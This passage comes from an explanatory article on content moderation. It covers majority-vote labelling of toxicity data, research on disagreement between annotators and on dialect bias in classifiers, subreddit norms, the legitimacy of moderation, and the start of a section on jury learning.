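# Community Norms in Content Moderation: Juries, Deliberation and Rules Written by Users

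## What does it mean to build community norms into content moderation?

Content moderation means deciding which posts or accounts break the rules of a platform or an online group, and what to do about them. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, defines it similarly. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) explains that the Act's definition covers any activity aimed at finding and addressing illegal content or content that breaches a platform's own terms, and that "addressing" can mean making a post harder to find as well as deleting it. On the largest platforms, company staff write the rules, and software and paid reviewers apply them. Users can do little more than report one another and complain about the result.

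A community norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about acceptable conduct in a group. Fans on a football forum may enjoy trading insults that members of a bereavement group would find unbearable. Building such norms into moderation means designing the rules, review process and software so that decisions follow the expectations of the people concerned, and not only those of a company or the people who labelled its training data.

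### One comment's path

Suppose a large platform forbids attacks on people for their religion but tolerates rudeness, and someone replies to a stranger, "You people ruin every thread you touch." The comment contains no slur or threat. If "you people" means supporters of another club, this is ordinary rudeness. If the stranger has just mentioned going to mosque, many readers will take it as an attack on Muslims. Whether the comment breaks the rule depends on what "you people" means in the context of the earlier conversation.

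The comment can reach the company in two ways. First, a reader may report it, usually by picking a reason from a menu. Seering (2020) notes in *Reconsidering Community Self-Moderation*, a review of moderation research, that a platform which limits what users can report in effect defines what it permits, and that people whose experience fits none of the categories may feel that it didn't count. Organized groups have also reported posts en masse to attack the people who wrote them. Second, a classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories, may flag the comment before anyone reports it. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, some teams build general models that can recognize a photo's contents or parse text, and "integrity" teams build on those models to enforce the company's policies (Meta, 2022).

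Meta's *How review teams work* describes a process in which software removes a large share of violations, often before anyone sees them, and posts that the software misses or cannot settle go into a queue for human reviewers. Meta gives bullying and racial slurs as examples of hard categories. Bullying often depends on the relationship between two people, and one person may use a slur as abuse while another uses it as self-empowerment. Reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge take these cases and can pass them up to specialists. According to Meta, their tools include one that highlights slurs by region, but it would not highlight a phrase like "you people," which can be hostile without containing a slur.

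Suppose the reviewer takes the comment down. Its author can appeal, a fairly recent right on Facebook. In *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process*, Bickert (2018) announced that users could contest decisions on individual posts for the first time, and released the internal guidelines reviewers used. An appeal gets the author a second opinion under the same rule, but no chance to contest the rule itself.

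Machines are taking over more of these steps. The digital rights advocates York and McSherry (2026) treat the change as permanent in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) relayed a report that Meta would send more of its human review requests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, by the end of the year. Elton (2026) described a similar shift at TikTok in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*. Accounts differ on who handles appeals at Meta. In March 2026, Meta promised in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Four months later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users could often appeal only to more AI. Meta's experts still write the rules, and the company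 says it is changing only how it enforces them.

### Five raters, one label

The classifier in this story looks for toxicity, the research label for rude, hateful or harassing content. The label has no agreed boundary. The best-known definition comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" of the sort that drives people out of a discussion. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Jigsaw's own researchers Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) called identifying toxicity inherently subjective.

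To train such a classifier, developers need labeled examples, and they pay people, known as annotators or raters, to label them. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) asked raters whether comments from Wikipedia discussion pages contained a personal attack or harassment, and collected at least ten answers per comment. They had tried several wordings of the question and kept the one on which raters agreed most. They also dropped raters who scored below 70 percent on a test. These are sensible precautions against careless work, but they also removed some of the disagreement before the researchers counted the answers.

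Suppose three of five raters mark the comment about "you people" as "not toxic" and two mark it "toxic." Under majority-vote aggregation, the developer replaces the five answers with the most common one, so the comment enters the training data as "not toxic," a label developers call the ground truth. It now looks the same in the data as "thanks for the link," which all five raters would have marked "not toxic." Nobody who receives the finished dataset can tell whether the two dissenters were, for example, the only Muslims among the five or in a hurry.

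The effect on the classifier is easy to work out. During training, the developer's software adjusts the model to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy. For a comment with label *y* (1 for toxic, 0 for not) and a predicted score *p*, the penalty is

−[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)].

With the majority label, *y* is 0. A score of 0.40 gets a penalty of 0.51 and a score of 0.01 gets a penalty of only 0.01, so training pushes the model toward near-certainty that the comment is harmless. Wulczyn and colleagues also tried using the share of raters who saw an attack as the label, which makes *y* 0.4 here. A score of 0.40 then gets a penalty of 0.67, the lowest possible, and a score of 0.01 gets 1.85. The same five answers therefore push the model's score toward either 0 or 0.4, depending on how they are combined into a label. The choice of label also changes what a score means. A model trained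 on shares estimates what share of raters would object, while a model trained on majority labels estimates the chance that most of them would.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Jury Learning* that a designer who has to make a decision needs to know who disagrees and why, which the share of dissenters can't show. They add that keeping every rater's answer separate is not enough, because a model that minimizes its average error will still lean toward the views of the largest group in the data.

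Majority voting makes sense when raters are looking for a fact. If each of five people has an 80 percent chance of correctly seeing whether a photo contains a dog, and they err independently, the majority will be right about 94 percent of the time. But this calculation assumes there is a right answer. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that many subjective tasks have no single right answer, and that voting can then make the labels inconsistent as well as one-sided. If two near-identical comments go to different sets of raters, and a phrase in both offends most of one set but not most of the other, the comments get opposite labels. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, conclude that people create ground truth through their choices about whom to ask and how to combine the answers, rather than discover it, which seems right for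 toxicity.

Perspective API, Jigsaw's free scoring service, applies one set of decisions about what counts as toxic on a large scale. Since 2017 it has returned a toxicity score between 0 and 1 for any short text, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). It takes no account of the speaker, the target or the surrounding conversation, so "You people ruin every thread you touch" gets the same score whether the thread is about football or faith. Hartmann and colleagues also found that Jigsaw's public definition requires a comment to be rude *and* likely to drive people away, whereas its instructions to raters require only one of the two. A publisher using the service must also decide what to tolerate by choosing a threshold, the score above which software holds a comment back or sends it to a moderator.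 Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

### One rulebook or many

Researchers call the system described so far "industrial moderation." *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its large scale, well-defined rules, and separation between the people who make policy and the people who interpret and enforce it. Facebook and YouTube work this way.

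Reddit, a site made up of thousands of topic forums, and Wikipedia rely far more on volunteers. In *Content or Context Moderation*, Caplan calls this arrangement "community-reliant": a small staff sets policy for the whole site, a large volunteer base enforces it, and groups of volunteers set norms for their own parts of the site. Caplan groups Discord with small firms that moderate by hand and in-house, while *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (2025) lists it with Reddit and the streaming site Twitch as an example of community moderation. Both descriptions can hold, since Caplan was classifying companies and the later paper examined how groups of users govern their own spaces.

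Caplan describes a trade-off between context and consistency. Under one rulebook, the comment "you people" should get the same ruling in every forum, made by a reviewer who has never seen the forum. Volunteer moderators know their own members, so those in a football forum can leave the comment up while those in an interfaith forum delete it. A user who belongs to both forums may find this baffling, and has no assurance that either group of volunteers is fair.

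Proposals to combine the two models often use the word "sociotechnical." In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, Chen and Metcalf trace the word to a British coal mine after the Second World War. The owner had installed large cutting machines that should have raised output, but output per worker was disappointing. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute found that the miners had worked in small, stable teams paid by weight, and that the machines had broken up the teams and ended the pride and rivalry that went with them. The researchers concluded that the owner had to treat machinery and work groups as one system.

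Seering recounts a case in online moderation similar to that of the coal mine. CommuniTree was a bulletin board that opened in the San Francisco Bay Area in 1978. Its creators opposed censorship, so they wrote the code so that operators could not screen messages in advance and had trouble removing them afterward. This worked while the users were academics and hobbyists who behaved well. After a 1982 tax arrangement put Apple computers into schools, teenagers found the board and filled its disk with obscenities, and it shut down within a few months. Either better software or different users might have saved the board, but its code was designed for a different group of people than the one that arrived. In moderation, a sociotechnical approach means designing the people, the procedures and the software together. For example, a jury of users is of little help if the interface hides the thread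 they are judging. A carefully negotiated rule also does little if the classifier enforcing it was trained on other people's labels.

### Where a community can come in

A community can enter this machinery at the labels, at the verdict or at the rule.

The earliest point at which community norms can enter moderation is the labeling of a classifier's training data. A platform could recruit raters from the groups a rule is meant to protect, or keep every rater's answers and choose afterward whose should count. Jury learning, a method from Gordon and colleagues, takes the second approach by predicting how each member of a chosen jury would label a new post. If the developer had kept the five answers on "you people," an operator could give more jury seats to people like the two dissenters and get a different result. A change at this stage is attractive because it affects every post the classifier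 scores. But the raters whose judgments the classifier uses never see those posts, and someone else picks the jury.

A digital jury is a group of users who meet online to decide whether a post should stay up. Jurors can read the thread to work out, for example, who "you people" refers to. But they take time over each case, and in the basic form of the jury they apply a rule that the company wrote.

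Writing the rules lets a community say what it wants to forbid. Members of a single forum might draft their own policy by arguing over concrete examples, such as the phrase "you people", or a random sample of users might deliberate on a policy for an entire platform. Researchers have also built tools for these procedures. Gordon and colleagues cite PolicyKit, a toolkit for encoding participatory decision-making in a platform's software. Someone or something must still apply the finished rule, and increasingly that is a language model with the rule's text in its instructions.

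A community that controls one part of moderation does not automatically control the others. If a forum votes to ban sneers at whole groups but keeps its old classifier, the software will still allow the kinds of comments that raters once marked as harmless. Similarly, a jury's decision to overturn one removal does not affect later removals of similar comments unless someone uses the verdict to update the labels or the rule.

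### Accuracy and legitimacy

It is difficult to compare all these arrangements by accuracy, although the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues identify two problems with measuring accuracy, the simpler of which is statistical. If 10 comments in 1,000 break a rule, a filter that removes nothing is right 99 percent of the time. They therefore recommend measuring precision, the share of removed posts that really broke the rule, and recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the system caught.

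Their other, more basic difficulty is that the act does not specify the ground truth to measure against. Both precision and recall depend on knowing which posts "really" broke the rule. If five raters agree unanimously on 80 of 100 comments and split three to two on the other 20, a classifier that matches the majority on every comment is 100 percent accurate by the usual measure. Measured against the raters' individual answers, it is 92 percent accurate, and no classifier that gives one verdict per comment could do better. If the same two raters are in the minority on all 20, they will disagree with the classifier on a fifth of the comments.

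Claims about error rates thus depend on an unstated standard of what counts as correct. Dupré (2026) reported in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that in November 2026 Meta said its newer AI systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans, while Meta employees complained that AI moderation missed nuance, particularly outside English. Both could be correct. When Meta tests such systems before deployment, it compares their decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and a system can come to agree more with those reviewers without getting closer to the norms of a particular forum.

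When people cannot agree on the right answer, they can still ask who should have the authority to decide. This is a question of legitimacy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses of the word. In the normative sense, an authority is legitimate if its power is justified, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, an authority is legitimate if the people under it believe in its right to rule. Weber thought this belief rested on tradition, faith in a leader or trust in legality, and it is easy to find online forums that rely on each of these.

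Pan and colleagues call the descriptive sense "perceived legitimacy", and they use a distinction from the political scientist James Gibson to separate it from satisfaction. Specific support comes from liking a particular ruling, while diffuse support is the goodwill that leads people to put up with rulings they dislike. A fair test of diffuse support is whether the author of the "you people" comment puts up with the decision after reading the removal notice.

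A moderation system can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. Users may accept a popular moderator who bans people on a whim, or reject a fair jury because it ruled against them. A survey can measure acceptance, but it can't establish that a jury ought to have power over other people's speech, and a philosophical argument for juries doesn't show that users will accept them. Some theorists don't separate the two senses so sharply. David Beetham held that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of" people's beliefs, so legitimacy depends on their standards as well as on whether they currently approve. Tommie Shelby has stressed that oppressed minorities often deny the legitimacy of institutions because they correctly see the social order as unjust. On a platform, a high average rating for a moderation system could hide that kind of refusal, just as a majority label hides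 the disagreement of two raters out of five.

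## Does it matter whose judgement defines toxicity?

If dissent like that of the two raters who marked the "you people" comment as toxic is mostly carelessness, a majority vote is an easy way to filter it out. But if people with different experiences reliably give different answers, the choice of raters largely determines the rule. Researchers have found some carelessness and some consistent disagreement.

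### What 17,280 people called toxic

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, paid 17,280 people in the United States to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Participants read comments in sets of 20, scored each one from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic," and answered questions about their backgrounds and their own experience of abuse. Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments. (The ratings later became the training data for jury learning.)

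All five raters gave the same score to only 15 percent of the comments. That figure exaggerates how much people disagree about ordinary conversation, because the researchers took more comments from the range of Perspective scores where a pilot study had found the most disagreement. Even when all five found a comment toxic, they chose the same set of categories to explain why, such as insult or threat, only 0.4 percent of the time. About 30 percent of participants would not have removed any comment from an online platform, including some who had rated at least one "extremely toxic."

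Kumar and colleagues then looked at who was more likely to object, counting a rating of "moderately toxic" or above as a flag. They estimated how each trait changed the odds of a flag while holding the other traits constant. Odds are the chance of a flag divided by the chance of no flag, so an odds ratio of 1.64 doesn't mean 64 percent more flags. For each ratio, the last column below shows how often a group would flag a comment that the comparison group flags 20 percent of the time.

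| Trait | Compared with | Odds ratio | A 20 percent chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion "very important" | Religion "not important" | 1.84 | 32 percent |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 29 percent |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 27 percent |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 25 percent |
| Aged 18 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.24 | 24 percent |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 | 22 percent |
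| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 | 16 percent |

Men and women did not differ significantly. People who had been targets of abuse were more likely to object, while those who had watched others suffer it were less likely to, perhaps because they had grown used to it. A platform that recruited raters with "experience of online abuse" would therefore need to say which experience it meant. Being religious had the largest effect in the table, although religious people are seldom the first group mentioned in discussions of online harassment. They were especially likely to see profanity and threats. The figures do not show whether religious and LGBTQ+ raters flagged the same comments.

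Kumar and colleagues showed participants every comment without its thread because classifiers usually judge comments that way too. As a result, nobody rating "you people" could have known about the mosque.

### What a near-perfect score leaves out

Developers usually evaluate a toxicity classifier against majority labels, often by ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random comment labeled toxic a higher score than a random comment labeled harmless. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. On Jigsaw's collection of 1.8 million news comments, the best published model had reached 0.95, which makes the problem look nearly solved.

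In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) asked how well such classifiers would perform if each rater's opinion counted as the right answer for that rater. But a rater may call a comment toxic on Monday and acceptable on Friday, and it would be unfair to count that inconsistency against the classifier. So the researchers defined a rater's "primary label" as the answer that person would give most often if they judged the same comment many times with no memory of having seen it.

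The first step is to estimate how often an answer departs from the primary label. Jigsaw's data include 100,696 repeat ratings, in which the same person judged the same comment again. If *p* is the chance that any one answer is a slip, two answers from one person will differ when exactly one of them is a slip. The rate of self-disagreement, *r*, is then 2*p*(1 − *p*), and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2.

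People waver more on borderline comments, so the calculation is separate for each level of disagreement. Among comments that 55 to 60 percent of raters called toxic, *r* was 0.291, which makes *p* about 0.18.

The next step removes the slips from the count. If a share *s* of raters called a comment toxic, the estimated share whose primary label is "toxic" is

(*s* − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*),

with any negative result set to zero. A split of six to four becomes roughly 65 to 35. Finally, the researchers draw ten labels for each comment from the corrected shares and grade the classifier's one verdict against all ten. The correction has a cost for small groups. Where the estimated slip rate is higher than the share of dissenters, the formula discards all of them as noise, including any who meant what they said.

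The two scores often quoted as a fall from 0.95 to 0.73 belong to different classifiers. The 0.95 is the published model's score on majority labels. The 0.73 is the corrected score of an imaginary "oracle" that always predicts the majority label and would earn a perfect 1 on the usual test. Gordon and colleagues also trained a real model with a popular design, and its score fell from 0.97 to 0.73. The oracle's recall was 0.49, so even a system that never mistook the majority's view would miss about half of the individual judgments that a comment is toxic.

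The oracle's 0.73 depends on how slips are estimated. With no correction for them it gets 0.70, and with another way of estimating them it gets 0.81. The researchers checked the method on 2,662 cases in which a person had rated the same comment at least three times, so that the primary label was fairly clear. The correction moved the AUC about a third of the way from the raw figure toward the one those cases implied, so it helps but is far from exact. The ceiling also applies only to a system that gives a yes-or-no verdict. A model that scored each comment by the share of people who object could rank comments better than the oracle does, though a platform would still have to use each score to decide whether to keep or remove the comment.

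Even the highest estimate is well below 1, a large contrast with factual tasks. When Gordon and colleagues applied the same correction to the task of identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses, the oracle agreed with 99.7 percent of primary labels. It agreed with 91 percent on image recognition and 63 percent on the credibility of news articles. A newer, more capable model cannot raise these ceilings, because they come from the raters' answers.

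The corrected score shows how many people disagree with a classifier, but not who they are. Gordon and colleagues warn that giving each rater one vote still favors the largest group.

### Whose speech gets misread

Many African Americans, and some other people, use African American English, a dialect in which "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday." *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reported that Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95 percent and the second 6 percent.

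To see where this comes from, they trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets that crowd workers had labeled. One classifier flagged as offensive 46 percent of the tweets in African American English that the crowd workers had not considered offensive. For tweets in English associated with white speakers, the rate was 9 percent. The problem didn't show up in overall accuracy, which was higher for African American English (94 percent) than for white-associated English (88 percent). The crowd workers had marked the great majority of the African American English tweets in this collection as offensive, so a model that flags almost everything in the dialect usually matches their labels.

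The classifiers showed the same pattern on tweets from other sources, where they were more than twice as likely to label tweets in African American English "offensive" or "abusive." Calling this bias assumes that tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average, an assumption Sap and colleagues state openly. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same tendency in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

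Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment in which crowd workers, three-quarters of them white, judged 1,351 tweets. Some workers saw only the text, some were also told the tweet's likely dialect, and others were prompted to think about the author's likely race. Among workers who saw only the text, 42.5 percent of answers said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone. That share fell to 33 percent among workers told the dialect and 30 percent among those prompted to think about race. The classifiers had therefore learned, in part, the raters' unfamiliarity with the dialect. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may instead have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

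Later studies suggest that the problem has continued in models released since 2019. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, scored text in African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than text in standard American English, and 8.8 times higher for "identity hate." Toxic-bert is an older kind of system than today's chatbots. Reward models are closer to chatbots, since they are used in training to score a chatbot's possible answers by how much people would like them. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences 4 percent less accurately on African American texts and often scored those texts lower than equivalents in mainstream white English. The study measured which answers a model favors, not which posts it would remove, but a company that uses a chatbot as a moderator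 has reason to worry about the result.

Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through Perspective, and a significant number of the accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), the study attributed this result to "mock impoliteness," a habit of trading insults that helps people in the group cope with hostility from outside it. Software that scores words without accounting for who is talking to whom can't distinguish these insults from hostile ones.

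Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, tested the weakness underlying the drag queen study's results, though they did not repeat that study on newer systems. They checked whether five systems, in eleven languages, could tell a harmful message from a harmless one that looks like it. The systems ranged from a keyword list to two current "guard models," which are language models built to screen text. They did worse than native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served speakers widened.

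### Changing the raters

If crowd workers misread a dialect, one remedy is to hire raters who know it. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) tried something similar at Google and Jigsaw in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* They formed a pool of African American raters, a pool of LGBTQ raters and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 news comments. A third of the comments came from a search for mentions of African Americans, a third from a search for mentions of LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither.

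On average, the rater pools differed little. The odds that a control rater would call a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of an LGBTQ rater and 0.99 times those of an African American rater, and the second gap could easily be chance. Differences were larger for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.82 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.71 times those of the African American pool. African American raters were slightly less likely than control raters to flag insults.

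Some disagreements between the pools cancelled out in the averages. One commenter complained sarcastically that an attacker was "not brown enough" to count as a terrorist. All five control raters found the comment toxic and none of the African American raters did, presumably because they read it as a jab at racism. Another commenter noted that a news story had left out that the killer was black and the victims white, and added "Jus' sayin'." All five African American raters found that comment toxic, but none of the control raters did. On about 12 percent of the comments, each specialized pool's average differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Those comments mentioned one of the identity groups more often than the comments on which the pools agreed.

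Identity can't account for all of the 12 percent, because two random groups of five raters would also sometimes differ by a full point, and the examples come from the most extreme cases among 25,500. However, the recruiting company admitted only people aged 18 to 35 who scored at least 75 percent on screening questions with approved answers. Both requirements probably made the pools more alike than the groups they came from.

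Goyal and colleagues then trained a classifier on each pool's answers. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detection, the classifier trained on the LGBTQ raters' answers had an AUC of 0.79, against 0.75 for the control pool's and 0.71 for the African American pool's. On the ordinary news comments, the African American pool's classifier did best and the LGBTQ pool's did worst. Someone other than these raters wrote the answer key for each test. As Goyal and colleagues point out, whoever labels the benchmark decides which model ranks first, and a key written by LGBTQ raters might produce a different ranking. The 2025 and 2026 studies of dialect and language compare kinds of text rather than kinds of rater, so they don't show whether a current model would behave differently if it were trained on another pool's answers.

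With five ratings per pool, it is hard to tell whether a group is divided or the sample was unrepresentative by chance. *DICES Dataset* (2023) addresses this problem by having a large and varied group of raters judge whether a chatbot's replies in conversations with people are safe. In the larger version, according to *SimBench* (2025), 173 raters from the United States and India assessed 990 conversations in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot, and each question received 72 answers on average. If 40 percent of a population would object to a reply, a sample of five will typically miss that figure by about 22 percentage points, compared with about 6 for a sample of 72.

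The designers of DICES also treat differences between raters as diversity, not as bias to remove, according to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024). SimBench now uses the raters' answers to test how well language models can simulate human responses, but this test doesn't settle whose answers a safety filter ought to follow.

### Norms at three scales

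The studies so far compare people by identity and experience, but what people accept also depends on the forum they are in. *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) measured how much norms vary among 100 subreddits (Reddit's forums), using 2.8 million comments that moderators removed over ten months in 2016 and 2017.

A removed comment shows what one subreddit's moderators rejected, but not what moderators elsewhere would have done with it. To estimate that, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each of 100 subreddits on comments its moderators had removed and an equal number they had left up. They then ran every removed comment through all 100 classifiers to predict which subreddits' moderators would have removed it. They grouped subreddits whose classifiers made similar predictions, sorted the comments by topic, and had three people read examples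 and name the norm behind each topic.

Eight "macro" norms were shared across nearly all the subreddits studied. At least 96 of the 100 classifiers predicted removal for the comments in question. These norms forbid, among other things, personal attacks, racist and homophobic abuse, misogynistic slurs and links to pornography. Another 21 "meso" norms held within clusters of subreddits, such as bans on personal anecdotes or on comments that only say thanks. The remaining 15 "micro" norms belonged to single subreddits. For instance, moderators of the science forum r/askscience removed explanations that relied on high-school science.

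One of the eight near-universal norms forbids criticizing moderators as well as abusing them, which may reflect the views of moderators more than those of their communities. Hostility toward Muslims and immigrants appeared as a norm violation only in a cluster of three subreddits devoted to videos and pictures. So if "you people" refers to Muslims, a newcomer can't count on most Reddit forums to treat it as a violation, at least based on their norms in 2017.

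The three levels are estimates from imperfect methods. The subreddit classifiers had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 71 percent. The three readers could not identify any norm in 32 of the 100 topics. A norm that nobody breaks leaves no removed comments, so the method can't detect it. Still, Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern in the written rules of 100,000 subreddits. *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance* reports that rules depend on the context of each subreddit but also have common features across the site.

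### Why the people affected should have a say

The argument for involving the people a platform's rules affect needs moral premises as well as evidence that groups disagree. The evidence alone does not prove that the platform should defer to them, since it is compatible with the view that one group is right, or that a company should pick a standard and stick to it.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the likely targets of toxic comments should determine the ground truth, on the premise that people with more at stake in a decision have a stronger claim to take part in it. But a removal also affects the person who wrote the comment. In the studies of dialect and drag, speakers lose harmless posts, so they have an interest in fewer removals. LGBTQ+ participants in the survey by Kumar and colleagues flagged more comments than others did, which suggests an interest in more removals. The same person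 can have both interests. Sabadin and colleagues note that making a filter less sensitive to a dialect will spare its speakers some wrongful removals but also leave them less protected from abuse. The premise therefore supports hearing from both targets and speakers, but it doesn't settle which comments to remove.

A second premise is that members of a group often know what a phrase means among themselves, and outsiders who guess will make mistakes, as the crowd workers did with African American English. This seems to be the most secure part of the case, because even someone who wants a single standard for everyone needs to know what a comment means before applying it. But Sap and colleagues improved the judgments of mostly white raters by telling them about dialect, so a platform might get some of the benefit from better instructions. Knowing what an insult means also does not by itself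 give someone the authority to decide how much insult a forum should tolerate.

Using expert raters does not guarantee an unbiased classifier either. Goyal and colleagues describe earlier work in which amateur raters mislabeled content as racist or sexist more often than feminist and antiracist activists did. But a classifier trained on expert labels flagged tweets associated with Black speakers as sexist at nearly twice the rate of those associated with white speakers.

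The remaining premise is that minorities need protection from being outvoted. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon and colleagues object that majority voting overrides the labels of minority groups. Goyal and colleagues put African Americans at 13.4 percent of the US population. If a developer draws five raters at random from that population, there is a 49 percent chance that none of them is African American and only a 2 percent chance that three or more are. Even if all African American raters agreed about a comment, they could almost never form a majority without other raters. That would not be unjust if everyone had an equal interest in the question, but it is much harder to defend when the comment is about African Americans.

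### Would uniform rules be fairer?

A critic can answer that fairness means treating like cases alike, and that nobody can know in advance what a rule permits if the verdict depends on which group judges the comment. Uniform rules also protect people from local majorities. This point is serious given the Reddit findings, because local control would not protect a Muslim user of a forum that has no norm against hostility to Muslims.

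But a uniform rule doesn't guarantee uniform treatment. The classifier that Sap and colleagues trained applied the same procedure to every tweet, yet wrongly flagged harmless tweets five times as often in one dialect as in another. Ghimire similarly argues that when a score is biased, a moderator who removes everything above a fixed threshold turns the bias into policy while appearing neutral. Treating like cases alike still requires people who understand the speech well enough to tell which cases are alike.

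The macro norms suggest a compromise: a platform enforces a common minimum and leaves the rest to each community. Personal attacks and racist abuse would be banned everywhere, while each community would decide whether to allow anecdotes or high-school science. This seems sensible, but a platform can't find the right minimum just by looking for rules that most communities already share. On Reddit, that would have banned criticism of moderators but not hostility toward Muslims. The platform would have to justify its minimum on other grounds, such as the seriousness of the harm, and the people who suffer that harm have something to contribute to the argument.

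### Groups that disagree with themselves

Another objection is that members of "the affected community" disagree with one another, as the survey figures show. If a straight participant has a 20 percent chance of flagging a comment and an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ participant has a 29 percent chance, about seven in ten LGBTQ+ raters would still let it pass. A vote among LGBTQ+ raters alone would usually reach the same verdict as a vote among everyone, and a minority within the group would be as powerless as the group was before.

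Groups can also have conflicting needs. Goyal and colleagues checked whether their classifiers mistook harmless mentions of an identity for toxic ones. The classifier trained on African American raters' labels did better than the one trained on the control pool's labels on comments containing "Muslim" but worse on those containing "gay" and "queer." Some people are both African American and LGBTQ, and the study had to assign each of them to a single pool. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that members of a marginalized group may be biased against their own community, and that it is unclear what to do when the pools disagree.

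These findings undermine any plan that treats a few members of a group as spokespeople for the rest. They are a weaker objection to consulting a community, since nations and companies are also divided and still make decisions by procedures their members can accept. But they do show that a platform needs such a procedure, with room for dissent and a way to resolve it, and can't rely only on hiring raters from the right category.

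Demographic categories may also explain only part of how people rate. Kumar and colleagues tested this by adjusting the threshold at which Perspective's score counts as toxic. Separate thresholds for demographic groups helped little. Splitting people by age raised accuracy by up to 21 percent, but splitting them by politics or LGBTQ+ status made no difference, and splitting by race slightly lowered it. Giving each person a separate threshold raised average accuracy by 86 percent, from 0.37 to 0.68.

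The contrast between individuals and groups is probably real, but smaller than the 86 percent figure implies. The shared threshold's accuracy of 0.37 is worse than tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question, because the researchers chose the threshold to balance precision and recall instead of to maximize accuracy. They also describe no separate set of ratings for checking the personal thresholds, so each one may only fit the few comments that person saw. The contrast is still consistent with the other results. In the survey, having been a target of abuse made more difference than belonging to a racial or ethnic minority, and in Goyal's study the odds for the different pools were close to even. How well demographics predict a particular person's rating is a separate question, and a crucial one for predicted jurors.

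People who have to live under a rule can reasonably ask for a part in making it, even if they would have chosen the same rule. Voters don't usually have to show that they would vote differently from their neighbors before they get a vote. So even if affected groups' ratings differ little on average from other people's, there is still a reason to include them. That reason supports letting people deliberate and decide in person much more than it supports a developer who adds weight to a demographic label in a dataset and calls the result participation.

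## How does jury learning turn a chosen jury into a classifier?

To make a toxicity classifier reflect different people's views, a developer usually has to recruit those people and pay for new labels, as Goyal and colleagues did with their three pools of raters. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues published in 2022, lets the developer choose whose views to reflect after the labels have been collected. It predicts how each annotator in an existing dataset would rate a new comment, and whoever runs the classifier chooses which annotators' predictions count and in what proportion. "Jury" is a metaphor, since the jurors are people who were once paid to label some comments and who never see the new comment or talk to one another.

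### Filling twelve seats

The operator starts with twelve empty seats, the usual size of an American jury, and fills in a "juror sheet" for each. A sheet can specify one characteristic, such as being Black, or several, such as being a Black LGBTQ+ woman. Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022) gives the example of a parenting forum whose moderator might want six women and eight parents among the twelve, with a mix of religions and education levels.

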